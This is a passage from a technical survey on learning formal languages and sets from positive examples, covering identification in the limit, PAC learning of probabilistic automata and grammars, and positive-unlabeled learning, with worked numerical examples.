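Angluin's theorem is about the whole infinite sequence of guesses. It leaves open whether a learner can meet a weaker standard, sufficient for some uses, which only requires the chance of a mistake after n examples to shrink to zero as n grows. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that no learner can meet this standard either, unless the class was already identifiable from texts.

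Under Angluin's definition, a learner that keeps switching between two descriptions of the correct language fails because it never settles on one, even though it is right every time. Kalavasis and colleagues modify such a learner so that it always reports the earliest language on the list that matches its guess on the first n strings. The modified learner would settle on one description, which Angluin's theorem rules out. So for any learner there must be a source on which, with probability at least 1/3, it names a wrong language infinitely often.

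The next step is a proof by contradiction. Suppose that for every source the learner's error probability eventually stays clearly below 1/2, say at 40%. We can then build a voting learner that divides the n examples into separate batches of about log n examples each, runs the original learner on every batch, matches up different descriptions of the same language, and takes a majority vote. Because the batches are independent, the vote is much more reliable than a single run. If each run is wrong 40% of the time, a majority of 101 runs is wrong about 2% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 runs is wrong less than once in a billion times. As n grows, the vote's error probability shrinks so fast that its sum over all n is finite. By the Borel–Cantelli lemma, the voting learner would almost surely make only finitely many mistakes, which contradicts the previous step.

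If a class is not identifiable from texts, for every learner there is a valid source on which the error probability is about 1/2 or higher at arbitrarily large sample sizes.

For classes that are identifiable from texts, voting gives a good learner. For any source, there is a number t such that, with probability at least 6/7, the learner for texts makes no more mistakes after t examples. If t were known, the voting learner could use batches of that size, and its error would fall exponentially with the number of batches. But t depends on the source, and positive examples don't show whether a guess is wrong. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore let the batch size grow very slowly with the number of examples, n, so that it eventually exceeds t, whatever t is.

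The number of batches then grows a little more slowly than the number of examples, so the error falls almost exponentially. More precisely, for any function g(n) that grows more slowly than n, some learner's error falls at the rate e⁻ᵍ⁽ⁿ⁾. If the learner also sees negative examples, it can estimate a suitable batch size from the data and reach a fully exponential rate for every countable collection.

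No learner's probability of error can fall faster than exponentially with the number of draws, except in the trivial case where no two candidate languages share a string. If two languages share a string, each could have a source that produces that string with probability at least 1/2. With probability at least 1/2ⁿ, the learner then sees only this string in n draws and can't tell which of the two languages it is learning.

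These rates can be misleading in practice because their constants depend on the source. Suppose the only candidates are {a} and {a, aa}, and the learner guesses {a} until it sees aa. If the target is {a, aa} and aa has probability one in a million, the probability that the learner's guess is wrong falls exponentially, but it is still about 90% after 100,000 examples. The theorem guarantees how the error probability falls for each source, but it doesn't give a sample size that is large enough for all of them.

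### Sources that match no candidate

Everything so far assumes that the support of the source is exactly one of the candidate languages. Real data will often break this assumption, because the sample contains errors or the candidates don't include the right language. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) drop this assumption in *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation* and allow the source to be any distribution.

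The learner then has no true language to find, so it needs another goal. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju first consider weak identification, in which the learner tries to get as close as possible to the lowest error of any candidate language. They define a language's error as the probability that a new example falls outside it. The error increases when a language leaves out strings that the source produces, but not when it includes strings that the source never produces, which Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju describe as "statistically invisible" to a learner with only positive examples. If the set of all strings is a candidate, the learner can guess it at once and have an error of zero.

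So even the most extreme overgeneralization counts as a success under the weaker goal. But this goal can be achieved for every countable collection, including those that are not identifiable from texts, provided that some candidate attains the lowest error. The learner looks at an initial part of the list, which grows with the sample. It chooses the last language there whose error on the sample is lower than that of every earlier language by a slowly shrinking margin. With enough data, the first language on the list that attains the lowest error very probably beats the finitely many languages before it by the margin, and no later language beats it by the margin, so the learner chooses it. The learner's excess error then falls at an almost exponential rate. Standard analysis gives a much weaker guarantee, roughly proportional to 1/√n, for the usual approach of choosing the language with the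 lowest error on the sample.

If candidates come ever closer to the lowest error but none reaches it, convergence can be arbitrarily slow. In Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's example, the source produces numbers labeled 0 or 1, and each number always has the same label. Each candidate language specifies labels for only finitely many numbers. Longer specifications can cover more of the source, but none covers all of it, and the learner can only guess the labels of numbers it hasn't seen. For any rate of convergence, however slow, some probability distribution over the numbers makes the learner's error at least an eighth of that rate infinitely often.

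Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju also study a stricter goal, minimal identification, which brings back the penalty for overgeneralization. The learner must find a lowest-error language that does not strictly contain another lowest-error language. When the source matches a candidate, this is the same as identifying the target. They prove that a learner can achieve minimal identification at an almost exponential rate if at least one of the lowest-error languages has a tell-tale set contained in the support of the source.

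Otherwise, a learner can fail even on a class that is easy to identify from texts. One example is the class made up of all the finite languages Lₖ and, in place of L∞, a language M that contains every string of a's and also the string b. A learner can identify this class from texts by guessing the set of strings seen so far until b appears, and then guessing M. But suppose the source never produces b. The right answer is then M if the source produces every string of a's, since no other candidate contains them all, and Lₖ if it produces only the first k strings. The learner must again tell an infinite set from its finite parts, and the misleading distribution defeats it as before. Every language in the class has a tell-tale set, but any tell-tale set for M must include b, which this source never produces. Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju prove that there is a collection in which every language has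 a tell-tale set, yet for every deterministic learner there is a source like this on which its chance of success does not stay above 1/2 by any fixed margin.

Finding the best candidate is also less useful when no candidate matches the source. A learner that has identified a matching language can generate valid strings it has not seen. Without a match, even the best-fitting candidate may contain infinitely many strings that the source never produces, and the learner cannot tell from the examples which ones they are.

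## Learning probabilistic automata and grammars from finite samples (from 1994)

The theorems so far guarantee that the learner eventually succeeds, but they don't give a sample size that is large enough for every source. Horning's enumeration was also too slow for grammars of realistic size. Since the 1990s, researchers have made stronger assumptions about the source and found some learners that need only limited data and computing time.

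The usual standard is probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. Given a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ, the learner must, with probability at least 1 − δ, return a hypothesis with error at most ε. The number of examples and the computing time may grow only polynomially in 1/ε, 1/δ and the size of the target, so doubling any of these three quantities multiplies the examples and time needed by at most a fixed factor.

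### Exact answers and a stopping rule

Zeugmann (2006), in *From Learning in the Limit to Stochastic Finite Learning*, keeps Gold's requirement of an exactly correct answer but also requires the learner to stop. A stochastic finite learner determines how many examples to read, then gives a single answer that must be exactly right with probability at least 1 − δ. It needs some information about the source to determine when to stop.

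Zeugmann's main example is pattern languages. A pattern is a string of letters and variables. Replacing each variable with a non-empty string, using the same string wherever a variable recurs, gives a string in the pattern's language. For example, the pattern 0xx gives 000, 011 and 01010. The learner keeps only the shortest strings it has seen and compares them position by position. The strings 000 and 011 agree in the first position and differ in the same way in the other two, so the learner guesses 0xx.

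The time this takes depends on how often the source replaces a variable with a single letter, and on how often two such letters coincide. Given a lower bound on the first probability and an upper bound on the second, the learner can compute an upper bound C on the average number of examples it needs. The chance that it still lacks the right answer is at most 1/2 after 2C examples, at most 1/4 after 4C, and so on. If both probability bounds are 1/2, C is about 76 for a pattern of length three, and the learner reads about 1,060 examples to be 99% sure. The lower bound on single-letter replacements serves the same purpose as Kapur and Bilardi's minimum probabilities.

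The number of examples a learner needs can be very sensitive to such bounds. In another of Zeugmann's examples, the target is a rule that fixes the values of some yes/no features and ignores the rest. The learner starts by assuming that every feature of the first example matters, and drops a feature when a later example has the other value. Suppose the rule ignores 1,000 features, whose values vary independently. If each is "yes" half of the time, the learner needs at most 13 positive examples on average. If each is "yes" 99% of the time, it needs at most 789 on average.

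### State merging

Most work on finite samples concerns a simple kind of source, the probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA). A PDFA has finitely many states. In each state it either stops or emits a letter, with fixed probabilities, and the current state and the letter determine the next state.

For example, suppose an automaton has two states, "even" and "odd", and starts in "even". In "even", it stops with probability 1/2, emits a and moves to "odd" with probability 1/4, or emits b and stays with probability 1/4. In "odd", it never stops, but emits a and returns to "even" or emits b and stays, each with probability 1/2. Its language is the set of all strings of a's and b's with an even number of a's.

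Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published a learner for such automata, Alergia, in 1994. It belongs to a family called state-merging algorithms, which Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *(PAC-)Learning state machines from data streams*, describe along these lines:

1. Build a prefix tree, which has one state for every beginning of a string in the sample. Record how many strings pass through each state, how many stop there and which letters come next.
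2. Keep the root as the first state of the automaton.
3. Compare a state directly below the kept ones with each kept state. If two states have similar futures, merge them, add up their counts and combine the branches below them. If the new state resembles none of the kept ones, keep it too.
4. Repeat until every state in the tree is either kept or merged.

Suppose 100 strings from the two-state automaton give these counts near the top of the tree:

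| State | Strings | Stop here | Next letter a | Next letter b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 100 | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| After a | 25 | 0 | 12 | 13 |
| After b | 25 | 12 | 6 | 7 |

Alergia compares the frequencies in each column. If an event occurs f₁ times out of n₁ in one state and f₂ times out of n₂ in the other, the test rejects the merge when

|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| > √(½ ln(2/α)) · (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The user sets α, and the chance of wrongly rejecting a merge is at most 2α per comparison. With α = 0.05, the square root is about 1.36. For samples of 100 and 25 strings, the limit is therefore 1.36 × (1/10 + 1/5), or about 0.41.

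The root and the state after b differ by 0.02 in how often strings stop there, and by at most 0.03 in how often each letter comes next. The learner merges them, so the arrow for b leads from the root back to itself. The root and the state after a differ by 0.50 in how often strings stop, which exceeds the limit, so the learner keeps the state after a. With enough data, it then finds that a leads from this state back to the root and b leads back to the same state, which gives the original automaton.

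With 36 strings in the same proportions, 9 would begin with a and the limit would be 0.68, so the difference of 0.50 would no longer be enough to reject the merge. The learner would produce a single state that generates every string of a's and b's. In state merging, too little data tends to produce overgeneralization, so a bound on the sample size must be large enough to guarantee that the tests can detect the real differences between states.

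### Identification with probability one

The first proofs for state merging concerned learning in the limit. Carrasco and Oncina (1999), in *Learning deterministic regular grammars from stochastic samples in polynomial time*, showed that such algorithms identify the structure of the smallest automaton for the source, in time that grows linearly with the sample. In 2000, Colin de la Higuera and Franck Thollard extended this to the probabilities, provided they are rational. The learner can then guess the simplest fraction within a slowly shrinking margin of the observed frequency, such as 1/2 for an observed 0.4987.

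*Identification with Probability One of Stochastic Deterministic Linear Languages* (de la Higuera and Oncina, 2003) extended the approach to some context-free languages. In a linear grammar, each rule introduces at most one symbol that can be rewritten further, but it can add letters on both sides of that symbol. For example, rewriting S as either aSb or nothing generates some number of a's followed by equally many b's, a language that no finite automaton can recognize. For the deterministic grammars in this class, de la Higuera and Oncina's algorithm runs in polynomial time and converges to the right structure with probability one, although they note that it may need more than a polynomial number of examples.

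*Learning Stochastic Finite Automata* (2004) proves that exact identification can't come with such a guarantee even for automata. For example, writing the probability 1/2 + 1/2ᵏ takes only about k bits, but telling it apart from 1/2 takes on the order of 4ᵏ draws.

The same paper shows that approximation is possible if the error is measured by the L∞ distance, the largest difference between any single string's learned and true probabilities. This requirement is weak because a learner can meet it by memorizing the sample, without learning anything about strings it has not seen. A lemma in Clark and Thollard's *Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples* implies that after about 50,000 draws from any source, there is a 95% probability that every string's observed frequency is within 0.01 of its true probability.

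### Clark and Thollard's finite-sample theorem

Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, used a much stricter measure of error, the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the source gives string s probability P(s) and the hypothesis gives it Q(s), the divergence is

D(P‖Q) = Σₛ P(s) log(P(s)/Q(s)).

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how much worse, on average, the hypothesis predicts the source's strings than the source itself does. It is infinite if the hypothesis gives probability zero to any string the source can produce.

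Their algorithm builds the automaton in steps, drawing a fresh sample at each one. It considers a new state only when enough strings have passed through it. It then treats two states as the same if the observed frequency of each continuation differs between them by at most μ/2, where μ is a known number. Under the theorem, the resulting automaton has a divergence below ε with probability above 1 − δ. The amount of data and the running time are polynomial, but they depend on three properties of the source, and the learner receives a bound on each.

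An automaton with more states has more transitions to find, and each may be rarer. The algorithm adds at least one transition per step, so for an automaton with n states and an alphabet of k letters, it takes at most nk + 2 steps.

A bound on L, the expected length of the strings generated from any state, excludes states that are rarely reached but generate very long strings. Suppose the source enters a state once in a million strings, but then emits a million letters on average before stopping. A sample of 1,000 strings will almost certainly miss this state. Yet the state contributes one letter per string on average, so a poor model of it can add substantially to the divergence.

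Any two states must differ by at least μ, the **distinguishability**, in the probability of some continuation. In the two-state automaton above, μ is 1/2 because "even" stops at once with probability 1/2 and "odd" never does. Halving μ roughly quadruples the number of strings the merge tests need.

For the two-state automaton, with L = 5 and ε = δ = 0.1, the formulas in Clark and Thollard's theorem require about 1.6 × 10²² strings per step. The part that covers the merge tests, which tell the two states apart, requires only 366 strings at a state. Most of the sample is needed to estimate the probabilities accurately enough to keep the divergence small. These are worst-case guarantees, and Clark and Thollard regard algorithms of this type as efficient and reliable in practice.

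In *PAC-Learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance*, Palmer and Goldberg measure error by adding up the differences in probability over all strings. A set of very rare strings then contributes very little to the error, however long the strings are, so the sample size no longer depends on L, one of the three parameters.

Baumgartner and Verwer's 2026 learner processes strings as they arrive, stores compressed counts and can undo a merge when later data contradict it. On one benchmark problem it cut memory use from 3.1 gigabytes to 123 megabytes, but across the benchmark its models were slightly worse than those Alergia learned with all the data in memory. Its guarantee still requires bounds on the number of states, the string length and μ.

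### Sources that match the type of grammar

A learner can achieve a small divergence without finding the language. Because a single zero probability can make the divergence infinite, the hypotheses that Clark and Thollard's algorithm produces always give every string some probability, including strings that the source never produces. In their other paper, they call such hypotheses "useless" to someone who wants the underlying language.

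That paper therefore makes the language the target, which requires choosing which distributions to allow. Ordinary PAC learning is distribution-free, so the learner must succeed for every combination of a target and a distribution. In *Grammatical Inference and First Language Acquisition*, Clark argues that this is too pessimistic, because people who know a language produce the examples of it, so the distribution depends on the language. Assuming one particular distribution would be too optimistic.

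Clark's proposal, partially distribution-free learning, lies between the two. If a type of grammar or automaton defines the candidate languages, the source must be a probabilistic version of the same type, and its support must be exactly the target language. For regular languages, the source can be any PDFA that generates every string of the language and no others, and the learner doesn't know which one it is.

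The error measure must then penalize overgeneralization separately, because otherwise the set of all strings would have zero error, as it does under Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju's weak identification. Clark and Thollard prevent this by requiring the hypothesis to be a subset of the target. The error is then the probability that the source produces a string outside the hypothesis.

The algorithm is again state merging, but without the step that gives every string a nonzero probability. If its tests all give correct results, the hypothesis is a copy of part of the source's automaton and so can generate only strings in the target. The theorem guarantees both this and an error below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. The sample size depends on n, μ and the size of the alphabet, but not on the length of the strings. For the two-state automaton and the same ε and δ, it is about 26,000 strings per step,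 compared with 1.6 × 10²² for the divergence.

This doesn't contradict Angluin's negative result, because the theorem rules out overgeneralization with high probability but lets the learner leave out rare strings. If a source for L∞ produces the string a 99% of the time and ε is 0.05, the learner may return {a} and still count as successful.

Clark points out that the learner doesn't need to know the bounds on n, L and μ in advance. It can start with tight bounds and loosen them as the sample grows, so that they eventually cover any source of this kind. But the learner then can't determine whether its current bounds cover the actual source, so it can't determine when its answer is reliable.

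Clark and Thollard also name two weaknesses. The number n refers to the automaton that produces the data, which may have exponentially more states than the smallest automaton for the same language. And μ may be exponentially small.

### Why distinguishability matters

In 1994, Michael Kearns and colleagues used the problem of learning parity with noise to give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can learn all small automata with a tiny μ.

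Suppose a source produces 100 random digits, each 0 or 1, followed by one more digit. The last digit is 1 if a fixed, secret set of the first 100 positions contains an odd number of 1's and 0 otherwise, except that the source flips it 10% of the time. A PDFA with about 200 states can generate these strings, because it only has to track its position and whether the number of 1's so far in the secret positions is odd or even. A learner that came close enough to this distribution could predict the last digit much better than chance, which would solve the parity problem.

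About 300 strings contain enough information to identify the secret set almost certainly, since the right set predicts about 270 of the last digits and a wrong one about 150. But there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets to check. Without noise, each string would be a linear equation and the learner could solve for the set quickly, but noise makes many of the equations wrong, so that method fails. Balle, Castro and Gavaldà, in *A Lower Bound for Learning Distributions Generated by Probabilistic Automata*, draw the same distinction for probabilistic automata in general, where a polynomial number of examples is enough and the obstacle is computation.

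State merging fails here because the states look almost identical. If the secret set includes the first position, the states reached after a first 0 and a first 1 give opposite predictions for the last digit. But each continuation is so rare that its probability differs between the two states by only about 1 in 10³⁰. With μ this small, a sample size proportional to 1/μ² is impractically large.

Balle and colleagues also asked whether a better analysis could show that existing methods depend on something milder than μ. They considered learners that use the sample only to compare the futures of states and to estimate the probabilities of events, as the known state-merging algorithms do. Under some technical restrictions, such a learner needs more than (1/μ)ᶜ queries for every c below 1. The hard cases are parities without noise, which linear algebra solves quickly, so this second result is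 a limit on the method, and a learner that used the data differently might avoid it.

Recent work has not removed either limit. *On the Statistical Query Complexity of Learning Semiautomata* (2025) still describes polynomial dependence on 1/μ as essential to the positive results for PDFAs. Kearns and colleagues' argument assumes that parity with noise is hard, which is unproved but still widely believed, according to *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026). Researchers conjecture that the problem is hard for strings of n digits even at noise rates as low as about 1/√n, where the best known algorithms are far from polynomial. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (2026) uses the same assumption to prove a new hardness result.

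Learning is much easier when the learner knows the structure and only has to estimate probabilities. *Statistical Guarantees for Probabilistic Circuit Parameter Learning* (2026) studies a related family of models, networks of sums and products that compute probabilities. When the structure is known and meets two conditions, an efficient algorithm reaches a divergence of ε with a number of examples proportional to (S + log(1/δ))/ε, where S is the size of the network. The paper also proves that no algorithm can reduce this number by more than a constant factor.

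### Context-free grammars and anchors

Even unlimited data and computing time may not be enough to recover a context-free grammar. Hsu, Kakade and Liang (2012) asked in *Identifiability and Unmixing of Latent Parse Trees* whether the exact probability of every sentence would determine the probabilities of the grammar's rules.

One of their examples, for a simpler kind of grammar, shows how this can fail. Each sentence has two words, a head and a dependent, and the head is equally likely to come first or second. If the only words are x and y, the source produces xy and yx equally often whether x is always the head, y is always the head, or the grammar is any mixture of the two, so a learner can't tell which word is the head from any amount of data.

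To test larger models, Hsu and colleagues picked rule probabilities at random and computed how small changes in them affect the sentence probabilities. If some combination of changes has no effect, infinitely many sets of rule probabilities fit the data equally well. They found such combinations in general probabilistic context-free grammars for sentences of three, four and five words, and expect the same at every length. Their version of these grammars gives every tree shape the same probability, which ordinary grammars need not do. For long enough sentences, the rule probabilities become identifiable if the two parts of each phrase are chosen independently.

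Horning had already noted that different grammars can agree on every sentence, and he used the prior to choose among them. In Hsu and colleagues' result, the equivalent grammars form a continuous range, which is a bigger problem for anyone interested in phrase structure.

Alexander Clark and Nathanaël Fijalkow gave conditions that rule this out in *Consistent Unsupervised Estimators for Anchored PCFGs* (2020). The main condition requires every rewritable symbol to have an anchor, a word that no other symbol can produce directly. The learner can then infer where the symbol can appear from the contexts in which its anchor appears. Further conditions limit how ambiguous the grammar can be.

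Suppose "kitten" is an anchor for nouns, while "fish" can be a noun or a verb. If 2% of the occurrences of "kitten" are in the context "the … slept", then 2% of all noun occurrences are too. If 1.5% of the occurrences of "fish" are in the same context, at most 1.5/2, or 75%, of them can be nouns, since a higher share would put "fish" there more than 1.5% of the time. The learner computes this ratio for every context and takes the smallest. The limits on ambiguity ensure that "fish" can only be a noun in some contexts, so the smallest ratio is exactly the share of its occurrences that are nouns. Similar comparisons between pairs of anchors and single anchors give the weights of the rules that build phrases.

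Clark and Fijalkow prove that estimates of this kind converge to the true rule probabilities as the sample grows. The learner then recovers both the grammar's phrase structure and its distribution over sentences. Their proof doesn't establish how many sentences this takes.

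## Positive examples selected from a known background distribution (from 1998)

The learners in the last two sections relied on knowledge of the source, such as a minimum probability for each string or the type of automaton that produces the data. Another approach starts from the distribution of all items, whether or not they belong to the target. A process draws items from this background distribution and passes on only those in the target set, so any two target items appear in the same ratio as in the background. A learner that knows the background distribution, or can sample from it, can estimate whether an item is missing because it is rare or because it lies outside the target.

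For instance, if drivers free to use any road would cross a certain bridge on 10% of their trips, the chance that 200 independent trips would all avoid it is below one in a billion. Some methods for inferring constraints from demonstrations use unconstrained behavior as the background distribution in this way.

### The hypothesis with the least background mass

The background mass D(H) of a hypothesis H is the probability that an item drawn from the background distribution falls in H. If H is the target, each of its members x appears with probability D(x)/D(H). The likelihood of n examples is therefore the product of their background probabilities divided by D(H)ⁿ. That product is the same for every hypothesis, so among the hypotheses that contain all the examples, the one with the least background mass has the highest likelihood.

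Suppose the background is uniform on the numbers from 0 to 1 and the target is the interval [0.2, 0.6]. An interval's background mass is then its length, so the learner guesses the interval from the smallest example to the largest. The interval [0.2, 0.9] also contains every example, but if it were the target, the chance that 40 examples would all fall below 0.6 is (4/7)⁴⁰, or about 1 in 5 billion. The learner's guess leaves out a strip at each end of the target. With 40 examples, the total length of the two strips is about 0.02 on average, and the chance that it exceeds 0.05 is about 3%.

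The learner could have managed without the background here, because the interval from the smallest example to the largest lies inside every other candidate. It needs the background when there is no smallest candidate. Suppose the target is [0, 1] minus one gap, which can have any position and width. Any space between two neighboring examples could contain the gap. Under a uniform background, the least-mass rule picks the widest space. If the true gap is 0.1 wide, the chance that any other space is as wide with 100 examples is below 1 in 1,000. If the background is unknown, the widest space might be a region where items are rare, while the real gap might be narrow but contain a large share of all items.

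*Learning from positive and unlabeled examples* (Mansouri and Ben-David, 2025) describes this difficulty with a quantity called the claw number. It is the largest h for which there are sets of points of every size from which the class can exclude any h points and keep the rest. The class of intervals with one gap has claw number 1, because the gap can fit around any single point. When the claw number is at least 1, no learner can guarantee a low error on every distribution without some information about the background.

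### Positive statistical queries

In *PAC Learning from Positive Statistical Queries*, Denis (1998) argued that learning from positive data requires extra information about the underlying distribution, and added this information to the PAC model. Many learning algorithms use labeled examples only to estimate probabilities, such as how often an item has a certain feature and is negative. Michael Kearns had called requests for such estimates statistical queries. Denis's learner can query the probability of a feature among positive items and among all items.

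If the learner also knows w, the background mass of the target, it can work out the probabilities for negative items by subtraction:

P(feature and negative) = P(feature) − w · P(feature | positive).

Suppose 30% of all items are positive, and a feature occurs in 35% of all items and 50% of positive ones. Positive items with the feature then make up 0.3 × 0.5 = 15% of all items, so negative items with the feature make up 35% − 15% = 20%, though the learner has never seen an item labeled negative.

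Denis showed that two standard classes of rules, k-DNF formulas and k-decision lists, are learnable this way. A k-DNF formula contains combinations of up to k conditions and is true of any item that satisfies at least one whole combination. A k-decision list checks such combinations in order and gives the answer attached to the first one the item satisfies.

*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Examples* (Letouzey, Denis and Gilleron, 2000) presents an algorithm that guesses w, the probability that a random item is positive, when the learner does not know it. Their 2005 article of the same title proves that every class learnable from ordinary statistical queries is also learnable from statistical queries about positive and unlabeled examples alone, if the learner can efficiently estimate a lower bound on w. The case in which positive items are very rare remained open.

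### Learning from satisfying assignments

A small w is a problem even when the learner knows the background exactly. Suppose each item is a setting of 100 yes/no variables, the background is uniform, and the target contains one in every 2⁵⁰ settings. A hypothesis that rejects everything has an error of only 2⁻⁵⁰, but it is useless to anyone who wants members of the target.

*Inverse problems in approximate uniform generation* (De, Diakonikolas and Servedio, 2012) rules out this answer by changing the goal. The learner receives satisfying assignments of an unknown Boolean function (settings of its variables that make it true), drawn uniformly at random. It must output a program that generates satisfying assignments almost uniformly. The program's distribution must be within total variation distance ε of the uniform distribution over satisfying assignments, which means that the probabilities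 the two distributions give to any set differ by at most ε.

| Class of functions on n variables | Result |
|---|---|
| Halfspaces (a weighted sum of the variables exceeds a threshold) | Time polynomial in n and 1/ε |
| DNF formulas with s terms (an "or" of s "ands") | Time n^O(log(s/ε)) |
| 3-CNF formulas (an "and" of clauses, each an "or" of up to three conditions) | No subexponential algorithm |
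| Monotone 2-CNF formulas (two variables per clause, none negated) | No subexponential algorithm |
| Intersections of two halfspaces | No subexponential algorithm |
| Degree-2 threshold functions (a quadratic expression exceeds a threshold) | No subexponential algorithm |

The positive results use an algorithm that De and colleagues call a densifier. It finds a smaller set that contains nearly all the satisfying assignments and isn't much larger than the set of satisfying assignments itself. The learner uses that smaller set as its background instead of the whole space, so positive items are no longer rare and a statistical-query algorithm can separate them from the rest.

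The negative results assume that certain digital signature schemes are secure. Anyone can check a signed message, but seeing many signed messages doesn't help a forger sign a new one. De and colleagues encode valid signed messages as satisfying assignments, so a program that generated new satisfying assignments would forge signatures.

De and colleagues note that a learner can still closely approximate a 3-CNF formula by starting with every possible clause and deleting those that some example violates. The learner can then check whether a given assignment belongs to the target, but it can't efficiently produce new members.

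### Positive and unlabeled data

In most applications, nobody has a formula for the background distribution, but a sample from it is easy to get. For example, biologists who maintain a specialized protein database can use its entries as positive examples and take unlabeled examples from a general catalog. Some of the unlabeled proteins also belong in the database, and finding them is a positive-unlabeled (PU) learning problem.

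Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, made the usual assumption explicit. Let y = 1 if an item x is positive and s = 1 if someone has labeled it. Only positive items get labels. Under the "selected completely at random" assumption, every positive item has the same chance c of being labeled, whatever its features:

p(s=1 | y=1, x) = p(s=1 | y=1) = c.

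An item is labeled only if it is positive and someone picks it, so

p(s=1 | x) = p(y=1 | x) · p(s=1 | y=1, x) = c · p(y=1 | x).

A standard algorithm trained to separate labeled items from unlabeled ones estimates p(s=1 | x). Dividing by c gives the probability that x is positive. For example, if c is 25% and 10% of items with certain features have labels, then 40% of such items are positive. A user who only wants to rank items by how likely they are to be positive doesn't need c.

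To estimate c, Elkan and Noto average the trained classifier's output over labeled items held out from training. An item that is certainly positive should score exactly c, so this works if the features clearly separate positive from negative items. If they don't, some labeled items share features with negative items and score lower, which brings the average below c. In an illustration with two overlapping clouds of points, the estimate was 0.193 and the true value was 0.2.

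Elkan and Noto tested the correction on 2,453 proteins from a specialized database and 4,906 unlabeled proteins from a general catalog. An earlier manual search had found that 348 of the unlabeled proteins belonged in the database. The correction did better than the best earlier method, as did a variant that counts each unlabeled protein as partly positive and partly negative.

The correction fails when selection is biased. Suppose half the positive proteins belong to well-studied families and half to obscure ones, and biologists have labeled 50% of the positives in the first group and 5% in the second. The overall labeling rate c is then 27.5%.

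| | Truly positive | Labeled | Labeled ÷ 27.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied type | 60% | 30% | 109% |
| Obscure type | 60% | 3% | 11% |

The method gives an impossible probability for one type and a far too low one for the other. It also ranks them wrongly, because an obscure type that is 90% positive has 4.5% of its items labeled, while a well-studied type that is only 10% positive has 5% labeled. More data of the same kind won't reveal the problem in the obscure families, because the data determine only the product of two unknowns, the share of items that are positive and the share of those positives that people label.

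One response is to estimate each positive item's propensity score, which is its chance of being labeled. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* instead proposes a new assumption about how people choose which items to label.

Bias does much less damage if each item is clearly positive or negative and one of the candidate hypotheses classifies all of them correctly. For this case, Mansouri and Ben-David analyze a version of the least-mass rule that estimates background mass from unlabeled items. Under random selection, it needs roughly d/ε labeled examples and roughly as many unlabeled ones. The number d is the class's VC dimension, the largest number of points that the class can divide into members and non-members in every possible way (2 for intervals). The learner doesn't need to know what share of items is positive.

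Under biased selection, the rule needs about 1/r times as many labeled examples, where r shrinks as the labeled sample under-represents any part of the target more severely. Obscure proteins make up half of the positives but only an eleventh of the labeled ones, so r is about 0.18 and the learner needs five or six times as many labeled examples. If some part of the target never gets labels, r is zero and the guarantee no longer holds.

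The guarantee is also much weaker if no candidate fits perfectly and the share of positives is unknown. Mansouri and Ben-David prove that even with random selection and unlimited data, the lowest error a learner can then guarantee is the best candidate's error multiplied by the ratio of the larger class's share of the items to the smaller's. If 10% of items are positive, that ratio is 9, so when the best candidate has an error of 2%, the lowest error the learner can guarantee is 18%.

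### Anomaly detection as a density threshold

An engineer who monitors jet engines has many recordings of normal vibration and few or none of faults. *A Classification Framework for Anomaly Detection* (Steinwart, Hush and Scovel, 2005) defines anomalies by comparing the data with a known reference distribution μ. The density of the data relative to μ is h(x), so h(x) = 2 where observations are twice as common as under μ. An observation x is anomalous if h(x) is at most a threshold ρ.

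They prove that finding the normal region is the same problem as ordinary classification. If the real data are labeled "normal" and artificial samples from μ are labeled "anomalous", with total weights of 1/(1+ρ) and ρ/(1+ρ), the classifier with the lowest error calls x normal exactly where h(x) exceeds ρ. This justified the common trick of generating artificial anomalies and training a classifier on them.

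If the data follow μ restricted to a target of mass w, then h is 1/w in the target and 0 outside it, so any threshold between 0 and 1/w recovers the target. For other data, what counts as normal depends on both μ and ρ. Suppose vibration frequencies range from 1 to 100 hertz and 20% of normal readings fall between 1 and 10. A uniform reference puts about 9% of its mass in that band, so readings there are 2.2 times as common as expected. A reference uniform on a logarithmic scale puts 50% there, so they are only 0.4 times as common as expected. With ρ = 1, the band as a whole counts as normal under the first reference and anomalous under the second.

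Steinwart and colleagues point out that many popular methods implicitly use a uniform reference distribution. The method also recovers only the region where data are dense, so it can reject a legitimate item because it is rare.

### Unknown truncation

Sometimes the learner has no unlabeled sample and knows only the type of background distribution. Statisticians call data truncated if observations outside some "survival set" never reach them. If heights follow a bell curve and an army records only recruits above a minimum height, statisticians can still estimate the middle of the curve from the shape of the recorded part.

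Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2018 that this fails if the survival set is unknown and could be any set. A set full of tiny, unevenly spread holes can make samples from one bell curve look like samples from another, so the learner has to assume that the survival set is fairly simple.

In *Efficient Statistics With Unknown Truncation, Polynomial Time Algorithms, Beyond Gaussians*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2024) first find a distribution roughly similar to the background. They use it as a stand-in to learn the survival set from the observed points, then use the learned set to estimate the background accurately. The survival set must contain at least a fixed share of the background, such as 1%. The background must belong to a known family whose densities have a single peak and meet several technical conditions. Multivariate Gaussians (bell curves in several dimensions) are one such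 family.

If the survival set is a halfspace or an axis-aligned box, the time and data needed grow only polynomially with the dimension d and 1/ε. For more general sets, they grow as d raised to a power that increases with 1/ε. Diakonikolas and colleagues had shown that statistical-query algorithms cannot avoid this growth even for some fairly simple sets, such as everything outside a union of boxes.

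*Fast algorithms for learning a Gaussian under halfspace truncation* (2026) reduces the number of samples needed for halfspaces to the optimal rate, proportional to d²/ε². *Linear Regression with Unknown Truncation Beyond Gaussian Features* (2026) uses learning the survival set from positive examples as a key step in fitting a regression, and drops the requirement that the input variables be Gaussian.

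### Imperfect unlabeled data

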